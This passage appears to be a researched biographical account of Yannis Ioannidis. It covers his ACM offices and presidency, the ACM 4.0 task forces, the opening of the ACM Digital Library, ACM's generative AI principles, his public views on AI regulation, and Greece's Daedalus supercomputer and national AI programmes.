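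Pharos is to use Daedalus, a supercomputer that Greece inaugurated at Lavrio, south-east of Athens, in October 2026. It can perform about 86 million billion calculations a second (85.69 petaflops), according to Euronews' *Daedalus* (2026). China Economic Net's *Greece launches Daedalus supercomputer to boost AI capabilities* (2026) ranks it 31st in the world and puts its budget at €58.9 million. The OECD had listed €42 million, though the two figures may cover different costs. Daedalus was planned before the committee existed, and the committee's contribution was to propose giving AI start-ups time on it. Athens Voice reported in October 2026 that the state research centre Demokritos also has a new AI building and a data centre linked to Daedalus.

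The first programme has also made some progress. The Ministry of Digital Governance now has a special secretariat for AI and data governance, which signed a memorandum of understanding with Athena in May 2026. The secretariat resembles the coordinating units that the committee wanted, but creating it is only a first step towards cataloguing the state's data.

Work related to the fifth programme had begun before the committee reported. Athena's annual report for 2024 records the release of the first open large language model for Greek. Greek research centres and the ministry have since taken part in European projects to improve such models. The committee had warned that leading commercial models handled Greek much worse than English.

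The research institute and the education platform were at an earlier stage when the OECD surveyed Greece in 2024, and neither had a start date or budget. The OECD also described plans for an AI observatory to monitor AI projects and training within Greece, but the committee's sixth programme called for a much broader one that would follow AI's effects on democracy around the world.

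## The ACM presidency and his statements on AI

Ioannidis held a leading office in ACM or its database group, SIGMOD, for 14 of the 21 years up to June 2026. He was ACM president for the last four of those years. During that time he commented on AI far more often than before, and ACM issued its own rules and recommendations on the subject.

### Offices and elections

He was vice-chair of SIGMOD from 2005 to 2009, its chair from 2009 to 2013, and secretary/treasurer of ACM from 2018 to 2020. According to ACM (2022), he also sat on the Publications Board and the ACM Europe Council, and he organised the council's first three summer schools, all on data science.

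ACM's members elected Ioannidis president in May 2022 and again in 2024, each time for two years from 1 July. ACM's *Association for Computing Machinery Announces Results of Leadership Election* (2024) confirms the second term, which is missing from accounts that end his presidency in 2024. Elisa Bertino, a computer security researcher at Purdue University, was vice-president in both his terms. She succeeded him on 1 July 2026, according to Purdue's *Elisa Bertino elected as ACM President* (2026).

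A nominating committee must put forward at least two candidates for each office, and members can add others by petition. MaDgIK's *ACM, Association for Computing Machinery has re-elected Professor Yannis Ioannidis as President* describes the 2024 vote as open to all active members, but ACM's *Bylaws of the Association for Computing Machinery* give student members no vote. The bylaws also limit officers to two full consecutive terms in the same post, so Ioannidis could not have stood again in 2026.

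### What the president can decide

ACM has 103,009 members and annual revenue of more than $100 million, according to *New role* (2026) by Tom Crick, who became ACM's secretary/treasurer in July 2026. Its highest authority is a Council of 16 members, including the president, according to ACM's *About Governance*. The Council sets policy and adopts the budget. A paid chief executive runs the administration. ACM gave that post in July 2026 to Alison Derbenwick Miller, who had spent more than 30 years at Oracle, according to *ACM Appoints Alison Derbenwick Miller as CEO and Executive Director* (2026).

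The president's main powers are to appoint people and start inquiries. He chooses the chairs of several boards, although the Council must confirm his choices for publications and the Digital Library, ACM's online archive. He also appoints the chair of the Technology Policy Council, which issues statements on subjects such as AI. He can set up temporary committees on his own authority, but they can only make recommendations. Ioannidis could therefore put a problem on ACM's agenda and influence who studied it, but he needed the Council's support to change policy.

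After his presidency, Ioannidis kept one of the five seats on ACM's Executive Committee as immediate past president. The committee prepares the budget and oversees ACM's boards.

### ACM 4.0

In his first column as president, *To the Members of ACM*, Ioannidis wrote that ACM had done well in advancing the art and science of computing, but less well in engineering and worse still in practical applications. He thought North America had too much weight in the organisation. He also wanted ACM to contribute to the United Nations' development goals and to open a hotline where members could get advice on ethical problems.

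These aims grew into ACM 4.0, a project to write a long-term strategy for the organisation's fourth quarter-century. In February 2023 he announced in Communications of the ACM, the society's magazine, that the Council had endorsed ten task forces:

| Task force | Task |
|---|---|
| Membership model | Find forms of membership that attract everyone who benefits from ACM and encourage members to volunteer |
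| Globalization | Bring more parts of the world into ACM's elections, awards, boards and membership |
| "Youthification" | Bring younger people on to boards and committees, and interest schoolchildren in computing |
| Code of Ethics | Teach members the code, and study how it could apply to companies as well as individuals |
| UN Sustainable Development Goals | Find ways for members to contribute to work on the 17 goals and the Paris climate agreement |
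| Open science | Help researchers make their work transparent and their experiments reproducible |
| Products and services | Review ACM's whole range, from the special interest groups to career support |
| Financial model | Design finances that can support ACM once its publications are free to read |
| Regional offices | Study where ACM might open offices, how large they should be and what they should offer |
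| Bylaws | Reconsider officers' terms and how well the Council represents the members |

None of the ten was devoted to AI, although ChatGPT had come out a few months earlier.

Ioannidis set a deadline of early autumn 2023 for all the reports while he was still recruiting chairs and members, but that proved far too early. In *ACM Statement*, which he wrote as a candidate for a second term, he described the task forces as "at various stages of development" and wrote that such a large project could not lead to concrete action within one term. More than 600 people had answered a call for volunteers. He said he was standing again to support the task forces until they finished and then to carry out their recommendations.

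There is little public evidence of what the ten task forces delivered. A search found no reports by them, and Crick, who served on the financial task force, mentioned it in May 2026 without describing any results. The task forces may have reported privately to the Council, but without their recommendations it is hard to tell which later changes at ACM came from them. The largest change of Ioannidis's presidency, the move to open access, began before ACM 4.0 existed.

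### Free access to ACM's publications

In July 2020 Cherri Pancake, then ACM's president, announced the goal of opening the Digital Library within five years (Price, 2020, *ACM Adopts Goal of “Opening” ACM Digital Library in Next Five Years*). Ioannidis's term as secretary/treasurer had ended the day before, so he was probably on the Council when it adopted the goal. In an interview with OpenAIRE, *Opening Computing Research to the World* (2026), he claimed no credit for the decision and described his role as president as helping to carry it out.

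In November 2024, the Council confirmed 1 January 2026 as the final date, and it voted on the date again at each later in-person meeting, according to ACM's *The Blue Diamond* (2025). Athena Research Center's *Yannis Ioannidis Opens Access to Knowledge for the Whole World* (2025) says the decision was announced at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum that autumn, but ACM's newsletter had given the date in July. The library opened on schedule, according to UKSG's *ACM now fully OA* (2026). Anyone can now read roughly 800,000 ACM articles, the oldest from 1951.

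The change moves much of the cost from readers to institutions and authors. Under ACM Open, a university pays a flat annual fee and its researchers publish at no extra charge. Other authors pay for each article. In 2026 the standard price is $1,450 for a journal article and $350 for a conference paper, or $950 and $250 for ACM members.

Some members asked Ioannidis why ACM should change a system that already worked. He answered that it worked only for people whose institutions could afford subscriptions, and that taxpayers often paid twice, once for the research and again to read it. This is a strong argument on behalf of readers, but it does not help an author who now has to pay to publish. In July 2025, ACM Open covered about 74% of ACM's articles. ACM subsidised the 2026 charges to give more institutions time to join, and has said that the lower prices are temporary.

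ACM also argues that open-access articles receive two to three times as many downloads as articles behind a paywall, and 70% more citations. Free access would increase downloads. The difference in citations is weaker evidence for the effect of open access, because well-funded research groups can more easily pay for it and may write more widely cited papers anyway. Ioannidis called the move "a calculated risk".

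ACM still sells a Premium edition of the library, with a larger index and extra tools, some of which use AI.

### AI summaries and AI-written papers

In December 2025, before the library opened, ACM added AI-generated summaries to article pages and showed them by default, so readers had to click a tab to see the authors' own abstracts. Many authors objected, and some reported subtle errors in the summaries. Michael Nelson, a member of the Digital Library Board, called the default "a terrible idea" in *If LLMs can write abstracts, what's our job?* (Nelson, 2026) and wrote that nobody had told the board in advance. He suggested that it might have been an oversight by a staff member or an engineer at Atypon.

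ACM soon made the authors' abstracts the default again. It now labels each summary as AI-generated and gives the date it was produced. Jack Davidson and Wayne Graves discussed the experiment in "Evolving the ACM Digital Library" (Communications of the ACM, 2026).

Nelson still thinks summaries could be useful if ACM wrote different ones for different readers, such as school pupils and researchers from other fields, and let people edit them. He suspects that researchers are hardest on summaries of their own papers and more generous about those on subjects they do not know. If he is right, the readers who gain most from a summary are also the least likely to notice its mistakes, so corrections by the authors are especially valuable. Nelson does not connect Ioannidis with the choice of default in his account.

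ACM has also relaxed its rules on using AI to write papers. Balzer (2026), in *AI-generated conference submissions*, quoted a policy that allowed authors to create content with generative AI only if they fully disclosed it, and barred them from listing an AI tool as an author. ACM no longer requires authors to disclose AI help with writing, according to SIGCSE TS's *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools*, the rules for a 2027 conference on computing education. The exemption does not cover AI used in the research itself, and the named authors remain responsible for everything in the paper.

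### ACM's principles for generative AI

The Technology Policy Council published *Principles for the Development, Deployment, and Use of Generative AI Technologies* in June 2023, during Ioannidis's first term. Its lead authors were Ravi Jain, Jeanna Matthews and Alejandro Saucedo. Generative AI means systems that produce text, images or other content. The document sets out eight principles:

1. Laws should limit the use of generative AI where this is necessary to minimise harm. No high-risk system should operate without safeguards, human involvement and clear agreement that its benefits substantially outweigh its harms.
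2. Lawmakers should address questions of ownership, because intellectual property law does not yet deal adequately with how these systems work.
3. People should be able to keep their personal data out of a system's training.
4. Providers should maintain public records where people can report a system's errors.
5. Any product that uses generative AI should make this obvious.
6. Providers should keep records of models, data and outputs where possible, so that others can audit the system or contest its results.
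7. The field should agree on ways to measure the environmental impact of these systems, and should reduce it.
8. Providers should protect their systems against new kinds of attack and leaks of private data.

ACM cannot compel anyone to follow these recommendations. They show what its policy experts thought, and Ioannidis's own priorities were somewhat different.

### His own views on AI

Ioannidis explained his views most fully in the Computer Weekly interview *ACM president Yannis Ioannidis sees a more humane role for AI*. The interview followed a panel that ACM organised at a 2025 conference on development finance in Seville. ACM's *View on Demand* describes the panel.

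Ioannidis argued that better technology does not guarantee fair use. He said most AI development serves "high-level cognitive goals" and does little for people who lack food, water or shelter. He wanted more work on crop yields, food waste and housing. He said developers should begin by asking a farming community what it needs, because people will not adopt a product they see no value in, however sophisticated it is. He also warned that AI uses a great deal of energy and could do more harm than good in poor regions without sustainable power.

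He applied similar reasoning to training, arguing that the first investment should be in people because money spent on AI will go to the wrong things if people cannot use it. A team he had worked with found that 87% of climate scientists lacked the skills to use AI effectively. The interview does not name the study or explain how the team measured skill, so the figure is weak evidence. AI tools have also become easier to operate, and people often learn by using them, which is a reason to buy some tools early. But scientists still need training to recognise wrong answers.

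Ioannidis told Computer Weekly that "governance must remain in public hands". Companies had driven much of the innovation, but he thought governments had to regulate how people used it. The argument is especially strong for welfare and public infrastructure, where people affected by a bad system often cannot switch to another one and can vote against the government but not its supplier. Ioannidis accepted that regulation would always be slower than innovation, and he wanted computing professionals to narrow the gap by approaching policymakers without waiting for an invitation. Moshe Vardi made a blunter appeal in Communications of the ACM, urging the profession to stop talking about "Responsible AI" and accept responsibility, "starting with ACM".

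Ioannidis discussed regulation again in a public conversation at Wisconsin. In an undated article about it, Robey calls him ACM's president and places the event in Morgridge Hall, which opened in 2025, so it took place between then and June 2026. Ioannidis called for "regulation on the use of AI", written with the help of legal experts, ethicists and behavioural psychologists. He also wanted people from across the humanities and social sciences to help decide how to apply AI.

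He saw universities as a counterweight to industry, which he thought wanted to reach its financial goals as fast as possible and without restrictions. Universities can study questions that companies have little reason to pursue, and they employ many of AI's critics. But his description does not fit every company, since Anthropic publicly supported California's AI safety law in 2025. Universities also depend on companies for access to the most capable models, which limits what they can check.

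In his 2025 interview with eKathimerini, he made a stronger claim for the humanities, saying that nobody can develop large language models without computational linguists, or AI without experts in fields such as history, law and philosophy. This goes too far as a description of how companies build these models, because the models learn language mainly from patterns in enormous amounts of text. It is more convincing as a claim about who should help decide how AI behaves and where people use it.

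In the same interview he spoke of "immense risks" from AI and quantum computing, and said that ACM recommends policies to prohibit the use of AI as a lethal weapon. A search of his columns and interviews found nothing more specific on extreme risks, and nothing on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) or on people losing control of such systems. His columns are mostly about ACM and open science, as the title of *Open Science, Open Access* (2025) suggests. Startups Magazine's *President of ACM to address critical AI themes at "AI Everything Global"* listed him for a panel in Dubai on the future of AI agents, but it appeared before the event and does not record his views. He may have discussed these risks there or elsewhere.

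A different Γιάννης Ιωαννίδης signed the July 2026 statement "We Must Act Now", on AI and the economy. He is an emeritus economist at Tufts University who also studied electrical engineering in Athens, as his interview in WIRED Greece's *Η επανάσταση του AI δεν περιμένει κανέναν* (2026) shows.

### Regulating use and regulating developers

Rules on the use of AI apply where a system affects people, such as when a bank decides on a loan or a hospital makes a diagnosis. The case for this approach is that the same model can write a poem or reject a job applicant, so the danger depends largely on what someone does with it. Banking and medical regulators already know their fields, and researchers remain free to build and test new models without first satisfying a regulator.

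California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers of the most capable models to publish frameworks that explain how they manage severe risks. Developers must also report serious safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

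Before any customer uses a model, a thief could steal it, or it could cause harm while its developer is using it internally. Rules on use are unlikely to deter a criminal already planning an attack. The developer knows how it trained and tested the model, but a hospital that buys access has no practical way to find every hidden flaw.

Regulating only the use of AI would therefore leave a gap, which is widest for the extreme risks that Ioannidis's known statements do not discuss. The gap matters less for the uses he talked about most, such as development projects and climate finance, where a public body can set conditions before it pays for a system. He also never said that regulation should cover only use, and ACM's principles already include duties for providers.

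The two state laws would only partly satisfy his demand for public governance, because they require developers to publish and follow safety frameworks but let each company write its own.
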